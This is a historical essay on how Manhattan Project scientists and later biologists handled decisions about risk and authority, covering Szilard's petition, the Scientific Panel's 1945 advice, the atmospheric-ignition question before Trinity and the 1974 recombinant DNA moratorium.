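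Others have combined the answers differently. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* counted the 72 per cent who wanted a demonstration followed by a new chance to surrender, a reading Gest calls correct. *Unexpected Opposition*, a page on the Atomic Archive website, says someone "manipulated" the figures to suggest that 87 per cent favoured some sort of military use. The 87 per cent is arithmetically correct, because 131 people chose an option that allowed for eventual full use. But the figure is misleading because it groups those who would have bombed Japan at once with those who would first have invited Japanese observers to a test in America.

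Kirstein explains that the "military demonstration" the 69 voted for could mean a limited attack on a military target with few civilians nearby, but that officials often used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing military and civilian targets alike. The ballot did not define it or say what would count as "full use". Under the first meaning, these voters wanted to spare Japan's cities until its government had seen the bomb destroy a target such as a naval base. Under the second, the bombing of Hiroshima matched what they voted for, because a single bomb hit a city containing an army headquarters and Japan then had three days in which it could have surrendered before the next one. Some voters probably intended each meaning, but nobody can now say how many.

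Nichols ignored this difficulty when he wrote to Groves on 25 July that the poll and the petitions "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon". Anyone who cites the 83 per cent as a vote against bombing Hiroshima also ignores it. The poll's results are clearer at the extremes, where only 15 per cent left the method entirely to military judgement and only 13 per cent wanted no military use at all. The poll did not include Szilard's own proposal, which was to publish detailed terms and wait for the answer.

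The poll was also rough. Daniels did not include the Argonne Laboratory or the Patent Division, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. The section chiefs decided who saw the questions, so their views may have affected the result.

The date of the poll is uncertain. The online transcript of Daniels's memorandum puts the voting on "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Historians usually date the poll to 12 July, which was a Thursday, and JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog, also places it before the Trinity test of 16 July. If the vote was on 12 July, the scientists voted before anyone knew the bomb would work and before Szilard had finished his final draft.

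### How the petition failed to reach Truman

Colleagues persuaded a reluctant Szilard to send the petition through official channels. On 19 July he gave Compton six unsigned copies and a sealed envelope containing the signatures. He wanted only someone authorized to open the President's mail to see the signatures. Compton sent the papers to Nichols on 24 July with his own summary. The next day Nichols forwarded them and the Oak Ridge petitions to Groves by military police courier.

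Nichols recommended passing everything to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought this would make it easier to control scientists with political ideas and to confine them to proper channels. On the same day, the War Department ordered the air force to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather permitted after about 3 August. Groves kept the papers for a week and on 1 August had them delivered to Stimson's office, where Harrison filed them.

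Accounts disagree about where Stimson was. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he was still in Europe with Truman, Kirstein says he had returned from the Potsdam conference, and Gest says both at different points in his memoir. The more specific of Gest's statements is that Stimson returned on 30 July. If he did, his absence cannot explain why the petition went no further.

In May 1946 Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recorded the official reasons for not sending the papers to the President. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question of using the bomb, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that sending the papers would have served "no useful purpose" because the President was out of the country. The last reason is weak, because Groves's own report on the Trinity test had reached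 Potsdam by courier in three days. The first would rule out almost any petition, since people generally petition against decisions that officials have made or are about to make. Arneson also described the petition as urging that the bomb "not be used in the present war", which omits the condition that Szilard had added to get it signed.

So the officers whose plans Szilard was questioning controlled his petition's route to Truman. He later joked about this in a short story, "My Trial as a War Criminal", in which Russia has occupied New York and he offers the petition in his defence. The prosecutor replies that he should have known better than to hand it to the head of his project.

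The signers also ran more risk than the covering letter had suggested. On 4 July, the date of that letter, Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask about his conversations with Szilard, hoping for evidence that Szilard had given away secrets. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945) records Cherwell's answer that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

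After the war, someone in the project's administration drew up lists that classed each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date the person had left. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' contents alongside Szilard's petition, infers that their purpose was retaliation. Kirstein sees continued surveillance but no evidence of a purge. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few of the signers went on working in the weapons industry, because many could not get security clearance and others did not want to make weapons.

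### Teller's reply

Szilard also hoped for signatures from Los Alamos and asked Edward Teller, another Hungarian-born physicist, who worked there. Teller refused. One online transcript dates his answer to 4 July, but *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) dates it to 2 July, based on the copy in Oppenheimer's papers. Transcripts also differ on whether Teller wrote that he should "quit working" or "keep working" if Szilard convinced him that the bomb was immoral. Only "quit" makes sense, because he goes on to say that he would hardly start protesting.

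In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) admitted that he had joined the project because the problems interested him, and said he had no hope of clearing his conscience. He doubted that nations could outlaw any single weapon and thought their only chance was to get rid of war. People might see the need for this if they learned what the next war would be like. His "main point" was that the "accident" that he and his colleagues had worked out the bomb "should not give us the responsibility of having a voice" in its use. That responsibility had to pass to "the people as a whole", which could happen only if they knew the facts. He therefore felt entitled to press only for an end to the secrecy, at least about the broad issues, as soon as the military situation allowed.

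Szilard and Teller drew opposite conclusions from the fact that the public did not know about the bomb. Szilard thought the scientists had to take a stand because nobody else could, while Teller thought they should inform the public and let it decide. Teller's view has the advantage of explaining why skill in physics gives nobody a special right to decide about war.

But the scientists could still speak as citizens, who may write to the President without having any special right to decide. Teller's plan also had a problem of timing, because the people could not take over responsibility for bombing Hiroshima if they first heard of the bomb when the government announced that it had dropped it. Nor did Teller quite keep to his own rule. He suggested that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for making the facts known, which is an opinion on how to use the bomb. Such use would also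 have made the deaths of people in a Japanese city a means of educating everyone else.

Teller later said in an interview that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition, and that he was ashamed of having given in. Wellerstein's evidence makes this hard to accept, because Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of his refusal with a note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views. In his memoirs, Teller concluded that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility, and that Oppenheimer had also been right that they knew too little about politics to have a valid opinion. He thought they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and given Truman the plan. This would have given Truman an option that only the scientists could supply, and left the decision to him.

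### What happened when the secrecy partly lifted

The government lifted some of the secrecy almost at once. On 12 August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, the physicist Henry Smyth's account of how the project had made the bomb. Szilard had opposed its release because he wanted to withhold technical information while the government sought an international agreement. He wanted to make the petition public, since it contained no such information.

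The Army at first let Szilard treat the petition as unclassified, and he offered the text to *Science*. Later in August the Army made it secret again and warned him that publishing it would break his contract with the University of Chicago. Szilard complained to the university's chancellor that the Army's definition of "secret" covered anything that might be "injurious to the prestige of any governmental activity". An officer, guessing at Groves's reasons, told Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed classified until 1958. In 1963, *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, by Knebel and Bailey, still presented the scientists' dissent as a story from "top secret" files.

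In the autumn of 1945, Americans could read how to separate uranium, but not that seventy people at the Met Lab had asked Truman for restraint in using the bomb. To judge the bombing, the public needed to know about the petition as well as the facts Teller had in mind.

The scientists had more success with the law on atomic energy. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed military officers to run the new field and would have imposed heavy penalties for security breaches. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence urged Congress to pass it. The bill alarmed many of the younger scientists, and the House committee had heard witnesses for only one day. After protests, the committee reopened the hearings, and Szilard testified. Groups from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which lobbied in Washington and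 explained the bomb to newspapers, churches and clubs. John Simpson, a Met Lab physicist who had signed the petition, testified before the Senate's Special Committee on Atomic Energy.

The May–Johnson bill stalled. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Special Committee, introduced a rival bill for civilian control, and Truman signed a version of it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act gave the project's laboratories and factories to a commission of five civilians, whom the President would appoint and the Senate confirm.

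This is good evidence for part of Teller's argument. In July 1945 officers could block the scientists' petition by leaving it in a file. A few months later the scientists were arguing in public with the War Department and some of their own leaders, and members of Congress, who answered to voters, made the decision. Nobody had to claim that physicists' views represented the public's, because people could now write to their senators.

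However, the scientists lost what mattered most for Teller's remedy. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets. Congress then strengthened the military's role in advising the commission and rewrote McMahon's section on the "dissemination of information" as one on its "control". The Act made nearly all information about making atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission chose to release it. It also allowed the death penalty for some disclosures meant to injure the United States.

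The next major decision about nuclear weapons, whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, therefore began in secret. Officials and their scientific advisers debated it in the autumn of 1949, and the public learned of the debate largely because a senator let it slip on television. Teller was among the scientists pressing the government to build the bomb.

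## The Scientific Panel, which disclaimed authority and gave a verdict

One official reason for keeping Szilard's petition from Truman was that the scientists had already been able to give their views through the Scientific Panel. The Panel's four members, Arthur Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, sent the Interim Committee about 350 words of advice on 16 June 1945. They recommended "direct military use" of the bomb, and then wrote that scientists had no special competence in military problems.

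### What the Committee asked

In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) begin by noting that the Committee had asked them "to comment on the initial use of the new weapon", which presupposes that it would be used. Compton remembered a narrower question. In a passage of his memoirs quoted by von Hippel (2010), he recalls the Committee asking whether the Panel could devise a demonstration likely to end the war "without using the bomb against a live target". By this account, the request came out of the 31 May meeting, where Compton had raised the idea of a demonstration.

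Oppenheimer remembered the Panel being asked a wider question. In April 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission was reviewing his security clearance, he testified that the Panel had to comment on "whether the bomb should be used". *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints his testimony.

If Compton was right, the Panel only had to say whether a demonstration would work, and it volunteered the rest of its advice. But if the Committee had asked the four physicists for a political and moral judgement, as Oppenheimer said, they had some reason to reply that this was not their field.

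Oppenheimer thought the Committee had asked because "a very distinguished and thoughtful group of scientists" had sent in a petition against using the bomb. He presumably meant the Franck Report, since Szilard's petition dates from July. It is less certain that all four Panel members had read the report. By one account, Compton took copies to Los Alamos on 14 June and gave them to the other three. The Department of Energy's official history, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, says the Panel "disagreed" with the report but not whether its members had a copy. The Panel did not mention the report in its recommendation, and in 1954 Oppenheimer summarized the petition as "No, it should not be used", which leaves out the Franck group's proposal for a demonstration.

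The panel members' own text is better evidence, because they wrote that supporters of a demonstration feared that using the bomb now would harm America's position in future negotiations. That is close to the Franck group's argument about trust, so the four probably knew it, though Compton could have described it to the other three in conversation.

### The recommendation in its own order

The Panel started with two aims: the initial use of the bomb should promote "a satisfactory adjustment of our international relations", and the country should meet its obligation to use the weapons to help save American lives. The second aim assumed much of the conclusion, because an obligation to use the weapons left little to discuss except how to use them.

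The four then recommended that the United States inform Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, before using the bomb. It should say that it had made considerable progress on atomic weapons, might have them ready during the war, and would welcome suggestions on how to cooperate. This was bold political advice, since the Committee's meeting of 31 May had concluded, according to Atomic Archive, that the United States should try to keep its superiority in case international relations got worse.

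Next the Panel reported that scientific opinion was "not unanimous". Some colleagues proposed a purely technical demonstration and wanted to outlaw atomic weapons. Others stressed that immediate military use could save American lives. They also thought it would improve international prospects, since they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The Panel placed itself closer to the second group.

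The Panel's summary left out people who wanted a demonstration first but would have allowed the bombing of Japan afterward. The Franck group took this position, on certain conditions, and so did most voters in the Chicago poll a month later. Someone who read only the summary would have thought that everyone who supported a demonstration opposed ever using the bomb.

Compton and colleagues then made two quite different claims in their verdict. They could not suggest a technical demonstration that would probably end the war, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

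Whether a demonstration would end the war depended partly on physics, but just as much on how Japan's leaders would interpret the explosion. Oppenheimer testified that the Panel had doubted whether setting off a bomb "as a firecracker over a desert" would impress anyone, and added that the destruction on a desert is zero. He also admitted that "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". He and his colleagues had assumed that an invasion was inevitable "because we had been told that".

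Some people with better information doubted it. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war. According to the Survey, certain American commanders and Survey members said in consultations in early June 1945 that blockade and air attack could force Japan to surrender without an invasion. The Survey published this only in 1946, and historians still argue about whether it was true. But if the Panel had heard it in June, its members would have had reason to ask how many lives using the bomb immediately would save.

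The Panel may still have been right about the demonstration. Nuclear Museum's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?* quotes Wellerstein's argument that if bombing a real city was not entirely enough by itself to end the war, an explosion that destroyed nothing would hardly have done more. But this answers only the question in Compton's memoirs. A demonstration did not have to end the war to be worth trying, because the United States could still have used the bomb if Japan ignored the demonstration. The case against trying would rest on the delay, the loss of surprise and the use of one of very few bombs, and the Panel discussed none of these.

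The claim that there was no "acceptable" alternative depends on how one weighs American soldiers against Japanese civilians, and both against the risk of an arms race, so it is not a technical claim. "Direct military use" was also a vague phrase for bombing a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, which is what the Committee had in mind. At least one of the four knew what sort of place this would be, since Oppenheimer testified that a committee had consulted Los Alamos about the targets and that those bombed were "among the list that seemed right to us".

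The Panel described its limits only after all this. It said that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in these general questions about atomic energy. It added that its four members were among the few citizens who had been able to think about them carefully in recent years, but had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

### Entitlement, competence and responsibility

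Someone who disclaims authority can be denying at least three things. If a town council asks a structural engineer whether to pull down an old theatre, she might deny entitlement by saying that the theatre belongs to the town and the choice is not hers. She might deny competence by saying that she understands cracked beams but not what the theatre is worth to the people who go there. Or she might deny responsibility by saying that if the council takes her advice and regrets it, the council alone will have to answer for that.

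One of these can be true without the others. Like the chemist at the well, the engineer might know best and still have no right to decide. She would also be to blame if her advice were careless, even though the council made the decision.

The Panel wrote that scientists had no proprietary rights, meaning that building the weapon did not entitle them to decide the question. It also disclaimed competence in political, social and military matters, but it did not disclaim responsibility. Compton and his colleagues wrote of "our obligation to our nation", and nine years later Oppenheimer still said "we" when he mentioned the men sent to see "what mess we made of those two towns".

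Both of the Panel's disclaimers were also limited. The four denied having rights "as scientific men", which left them whatever rights they had as citizens, and they denied only a "special" competence. Between the two denials they mentioned a small credential, that they had thought about the subject for years when few other citizens had been able to. Franck's group had combined modesty and credentials in much the same way, but at the start of its report, before giving any advice.

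### Whether the disclaimer fits the verdict

Whether to use a new weapon on an enemy's city is clearly a military and political question. The Panel said the question had only one acceptable answer, then said in the next paragraph that it had no special competence in military and political problems.

The Panel could offer an opinion on a subject in which it claimed no expertise without contradicting itself, but it is hard to say how much weight Stimson should have given that opinion. If the disclaimer was true, then apart from its technical content the verdict was the view of four thoughtful citizens, and deserved no more deference than the opposite view that seven scientists gave in the Franck Report. But the Committee had chosen the four because they were leading physicists, and Oppenheimer signed the recommendation on behalf of a body called the Scientific Panel.

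Much can still be said in the Panel's defense. The Committee had asked for the Panel's opinion, and the four scientists gave it in confidence to officials who were free to reject it, so they did not authorize themselves to do anything. If they had refused to answer, the Committee would have gone ahead knowing less. They told the Committee that other scientists disagreed, and they recommended approaching the Soviet Union, which the Committee had shown little sign of wanting to do. They also said plainly that they were not experts on war or politics, a disclaimer many advisers omit.

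This defence is a good answer to the charge that the Panel usurped a decision, but a weaker answer to the complaint that it marked its limits in the wrong place. The Panel ended with a general statement of modesty and did not tell Stimson which parts of its verdict came from physics and which from guesswork about Tokyo. He would have learned more if the Panel had said, as Oppenheimer did in 1954, that it had seen no intelligence on Japan and was relying on what others had told it about an invasion.

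He also told the 1954 hearing that the Panel's answer was "characteristic of how technical people should answer questions". He had not been able to reread the document, and his summary was more cautious than the original. He recalled the Panel saying that being scientists did not especially qualify them, that opinion was divided, that saving lives and the stability of the postwar world mattered most, and that a desert explosion would not impress. His version is a good model for technical advisers, but it omits the Panel's statement that there was no acceptable alternative.

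Von Hippel puts some of the blame on the Committee, because its question ignored what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack. That criticism fits the question as Compton's memoirs give it, which was only about ending the war. But it excuses the Panel less than it seems to, because the four members raised international relations themselves and, without giving a reason, sided with colleagues who thought immediate use would improve them. The political outlook of at least one member might explain this. Byers quotes a 1946 essay in which Compton proposed that an air force with atomic bombs, dispersed over the earth, should serve as a world police.

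### Disagreement among the four

The Panel reported disagreement among "our scientific colleagues" but referred to itself as "we" throughout. Oppenheimer later described opinion as divided "among us", which could mean the Panel or scientists in general.

There is fairly good evidence that Lawrence had doubts. Byers notes that Compton, who was there, described Lawrence as reluctant to go along with the advice until the others persuaded him. Teller goes much further in *Seven Hours of Reminiscences* (1983), writing that only Oppenheimer was for immediate use, that Compton and Lawrence both favoured a demonstration first, and that Lawrence held out longest. He adds that Fermi rarely voiced disagreement with the majority, perhaps because he had lived for years under Fascism.

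Teller was not on the Panel, and he was writing 38 years later, after a long quarrel with Oppenheimer. His description of Lawrence's position agrees with Compton's account, but his description of Compton's is hard to believe, because Compton's covering note to the Franck Report had stressed the lives the bomb would save. Teller also claims that only Fermi and Oppenheimer understood the bomb's mechanics and expected effects. If so, Compton and Lawrence were less able to judge whether a demonstration was feasible, a question on which the Panel had claimed some competence.

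Whatever happened among the four panel members, the Committee read a unanimous recommendation. It would have learned more about the limits of the advice from one line recording Lawrence's hesitation than from the whole paragraph on proprietary rights.

### Whether the advice changed anything

By the time the Panel reported, the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb as soon as possible. According to Byers, the minutes of 1 June show that Byrnes made the proposal, and historians believe Truman met Byrnes later that day and made his decision then. Stimson's diary for 6 June also suggests that the matter was settled. If so, the Panel reported at least ten days after the decision.

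Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, questions whether there was a decision for anyone to influence. He challenges the familiar story that American leaders chose between the bomb and an invasion. Ross (2026) summarizes the argument in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*. In his summary, the project Truman inherited was "essentially self-sustaining" and did not need his input, there was no substantive debate about whether to drop the bomb, and Truman's main contribution was to do nothing. If this is right, the committee that advised using the bomb, and the panel that advised the committee, were endorsing something already under way.

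Byers, a physicist, gives the advisers a larger part. She thinks the Interim Committee had an "important, if not crucial" role in Truman's decision, and she describes Compton and Oppenheimer as mediating between their colleagues and the political leaders. In her account, the Panel supported existing advice to bomb Japan after the Franck Report had challenged it. The Department of Energy's history says the Committee "sided with" the Panel on 21 June, which suggests a more open contest.

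The Committee's response to the Panel's two recommendations supports Wellerstein's view. The Committee had already decided to recommend using the bomb, and it accepted the Panel's advice to do so. It weakened the Panel's other recommendation, which it had not sought, to tell four countries about the weapon and invite their suggestions. It concluded only that Truman should mention at his July meeting with the Allied leaders that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. According to Atomic Archive, Stimson suggested on 3 July that Truman also tell Stalin the bomb could become a force for peace with proper agreements, which was closer to what the Panel had wanted.

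However, the plan was not completely fixed. Ross recounts that Stimson persuaded Truman to remove Kyoto, the planners' first choice, from the target list, and that Truman stopped further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki. Bard, a member of the Committee, changed his mind about attacking without warning. Since an adviser with access could sometimes change the plan, a divided Panel might have helped Bard and Stimson argue for changes. The Panel's unanimous answer most likely made it easier for the Committee to keep its recommendation, but nobody can show that a different answer would have prevented the bombing.

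### A test for a disclaimer

One can test any disclaimer by asking what the speaker would have done differently without it. A judge who says she is too close to a case can act on that by stepping down. If she rules anyway, her admission changes nothing for the parties.

The disclaimer in the Panel's last paragraph does not change either of its recommendations. To act on the disclaimer, the four scientists could have described what a demonstration would involve and how likely the device was to fail, and left people who studied Japan to judge how its leaders would react. Or they could have set out the case for each option without choosing one.

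Neither course is obviously better. Thorpe (2006), in *Oppenheimer*, cites the philosopher Herbert Marcuse's warning that a scientist who claims neutrality without the power to resist interference becomes "the victim and assistant of any power that chooses to use you". A Panel that had confined itself to physics might have served the planners just as well, and it could not have recommended telling the Russians. Perhaps the four were right to give a political opinion, but then they needed to defend it as one, with reasons that officials could check.

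One weakness of the test is that outsiders cannot see the advice a speaker would have given without the disclaimer. The disclaimer might have led the Panel to soften its verdict in drafting, or Stimson to discount it, but no record shows either. The speakers' conduct on other occasions gives some indication. On 17 August, with the war just over, the same four wrote to Stimson about future work on atomic energy, again at the Committee's request. *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) also contains opinions on the future of national security, so the four did not treat their lack of special competence as a reason to keep to technical subjects.

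Oppenheimer may have applied the principle more strictly to others than to himself. Teller recalled that, within weeks of signing the Panel's recommendation, Oppenheimer said scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions, and that the leaders in Washington understood the psychology of the Japanese. Teller's letters from the time cast doubt on his story, but if it is true, Oppenheimer was asking Szilard's supporters to stay silent on a decision about which he had already given his own advice.

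## Accepting or refusing a risk to everyone, before Trinity and in 1974

The Interim Committee had at least asked the Scientific Panel for its opinion. Three years earlier, two of the Panel's members, Oppenheimer and Compton, had considered a question no official had asked them: whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air and kill everyone on earth. They let the work continue. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues suspected that some of their experiments might spread disease, and they stopped them. Neither group consulted the people it might have harmed, yet the biologists' choice seems easier to justify. There are good reasons for that impression, but they don't apply in every case.

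### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The bombs of 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, also releases energy, but the nuclei repel one another electrically and join only at extremely high temperatures. In the summer of 1942 a few theorists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss bomb physics. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, remembered "maybe eight physicists or so" in an interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller asked them what an atomic bomb would do to the nitrogen that makes up most of the air. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the reaction could spread around the planet.

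Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan, where Compton was on holiday, to tell him about the danger. Nautilus dates the trip to July 1943, but Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, put it in the summer of 1942, which agrees with Bethe's memory. The two men decided to continue work on the bomb while others worked out how great the danger was. Bethe had meanwhile studied the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, he soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer.

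His colleagues Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report of 1946. They reasoned that burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the most energetic result is a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, with a release of 17.7 million electronvolts. The average power that fusion supplies for each nitrogen nucleus is

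P = ½ n⟨σv⟩Q

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit volume, and Q is the energy from one reaction. The cross section, σ, is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, and v is their relative speed. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds at a given temperature.

Burning air loses energy through its electrons. Hot nuclei share their energy with nearby electrons, which give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. If L is the power lost in this way, the air can keep burning only where P is greater than L. Konopinski and his co-authors called the ratio L/P the "safety factor" and found that it fell as the air grew hotter but stayed above 1 at every temperature. Reaching the temperatures where the margin was thinnest would have required a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

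Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed high-energy nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that all the energy would stay where it was released. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reaction and found it less likely than the report had assumed.

These results came after Trinity. Bethe insisted that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test, and he had good reason for confidence because the calculation was so cautious. However, Wiescher and Langanke point out that without measurements the physicists could not yet call ignition impossible. In October 1945, Teller told Fermi he thought the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Even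 the 1946 report left open a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it recommended more work.

### Compton's threshold, and who was asked

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday supplement. She reported that he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

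It is unclear where either number came from. Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which a reader could derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about Compton's figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities.

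Kent thinks Compton probably did state the threshold, because Compton never corrected a story that portrayed him as risking human extinction. The Nautilus article casts more doubt on the whole interview, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The threshold may be Compton's real opinion in 1942, a number he invented years later, or Buck's mistake, so it is poor evidence of how the physicists made their decision.

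Still, the story helps to separate two claims that an expert might make. Bethe said that the air could not burn, which he needed only competence in physics to judge. If he was right, the test put nobody at risk in this way. Compton, in Buck's version, said that a small chance of burning it was acceptable, which no calculation could show. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million means an average of roughly 7,000 deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later. People could have disagreed about whether shortening the war was worth that risk.

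Very few people had the opportunity to refuse the risk. In Bethe's account, physicists both raised and answered the question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Compton never saw Bethe's calculations, and Bethe thought this was why Compton still had the idea "spooking in his mind". Before Trinity, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would ignite the atmosphere. Conant, a member of the Interim Committee who watched the explosion, wrote that the flash lasted so long that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had ignited. At least one senior official therefore knew of the idea, but neither Bethe nor Buck describes anyone raising it with Roosevelt or Truman.

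Adolf Hitler heard of a similar fear. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and getting no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of ruling a burning planet.

The American public heard about the danger after the war. Time reported that Bethe had told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In March 1946, Bethe (1946) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there had been "much public discussion" of the subject. That month Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote to Bethe, worried that an underwater explosion in the coming naval tests might set off a reaction in the sea. Bridgman thought the case for running even the slightest risk of this was "exceedingly weak".

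If Truman had been told of the risk, he could have consented for the United States, in the sense that his office let him accept wartime risks on its behalf. But everyone shares the atmosphere, and no institution in 1945 could have accepted the risk for the whole world. As a substitute for consent, Kent suggests that societies agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, with experts who have no stake in it taking part in the debate. This would not give every person a veto, but it would at least prevent the people who want to run an experiment from also setting the limits.

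### How the moratorium of 1974 arose

The biologists' worry began with one of Berg's plans. He studied SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, and in 1971 his student Janet Mertz told a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that his group meant to put it into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher there, objected that the bacterium might carry the virus's genes into people. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg was indignant but dropped that part of the work. Mertz later said she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

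Then Cohen and Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, made joining DNA much easier. Researchers began calling Berg to ask for materials. Some were planning what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that they had not thought about the dangers.

After the vote at the Gordon Research Conference in June 1973, Singer and Söll (1973) wrote a letter that called certain hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public" but did not ask anyone to stop work. The idea of a pause came in April 1974, when Berg met a few colleagues at MIT. He told Discover that the group did not know whether there was any danger, and decided that "the only honest thing to do" was to write to their friends and suggest pausing some experiments.

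The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared that July over eleven names, including those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The moratorium covered two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those strains did not already have. This type also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
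- Type 2: joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Such molecules might spread more easily through the bacteria in people and animals, and perhaps cause cancer or other diseases.

The signers were more lenient about a third kind of work, joining animal DNA to bacterial plasmids or viruses. They asked scientists to weigh such plans carefully, because many animal cells contain sequences in common with tumour viruses, but did not ask them to defer the work. Biologists could therefore have kept to the moratorium and still put toad genes into *E. coli*, though people sometimes describe it as a halt to recombinant DNA research.

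Berg and colleagues also asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the following year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists would have to postpone or even abandon some worthwhile experiments.

The request had no legal force, and the signers could not punish anyone who ignored it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* still describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so it is safer to say that no violation became known. David Baltimore of MIT, one of the signers, set aside his polio studies. Seven months after the request, the participants at Asilomar replaced the pause with containment rules.

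### Scientists who thought the pause needless

Many scientists protested. Philip Abelson edited *Science*, which had printed the letter. He worried that the debate would needlessly alarm the public and bring "harmful restrictions on all scientific research".

Watson objected most loudly, although he had signed. He had suggested the international meeting, partly to keep the delay short. By the time it met, he wanted to lift the moratorium with or without guidelines, and thought himself a "jackass" for having supported it. In 1977 he called the pause "a silly emotional response" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. Watson (1978) titled a later piece *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*.

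Later experience was consistent with his view of the danger. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter saying that researchers had done more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and seen "no indication of harm". But nobody had that evidence in July 1974, and researchers did much of the work under containment rules, so the results can't show what would have happened without them. Watson also called the affair a "tactical mistake", which is a judgement about the interests of scientists. People living near a laboratory might have wanted a pause even if it was a tactical mistake for biologists.

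### The secret that physicists failed to keep in 1939

Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the moratorium to a 1939 attempt by physicists to stop publishing results that might help Germany. That attempt failed within weeks.

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that uranium nuclei could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction would result. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that when Szilard urged Fermi to keep such work private, Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that a chain reaction might make it possible to build bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He said that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy.

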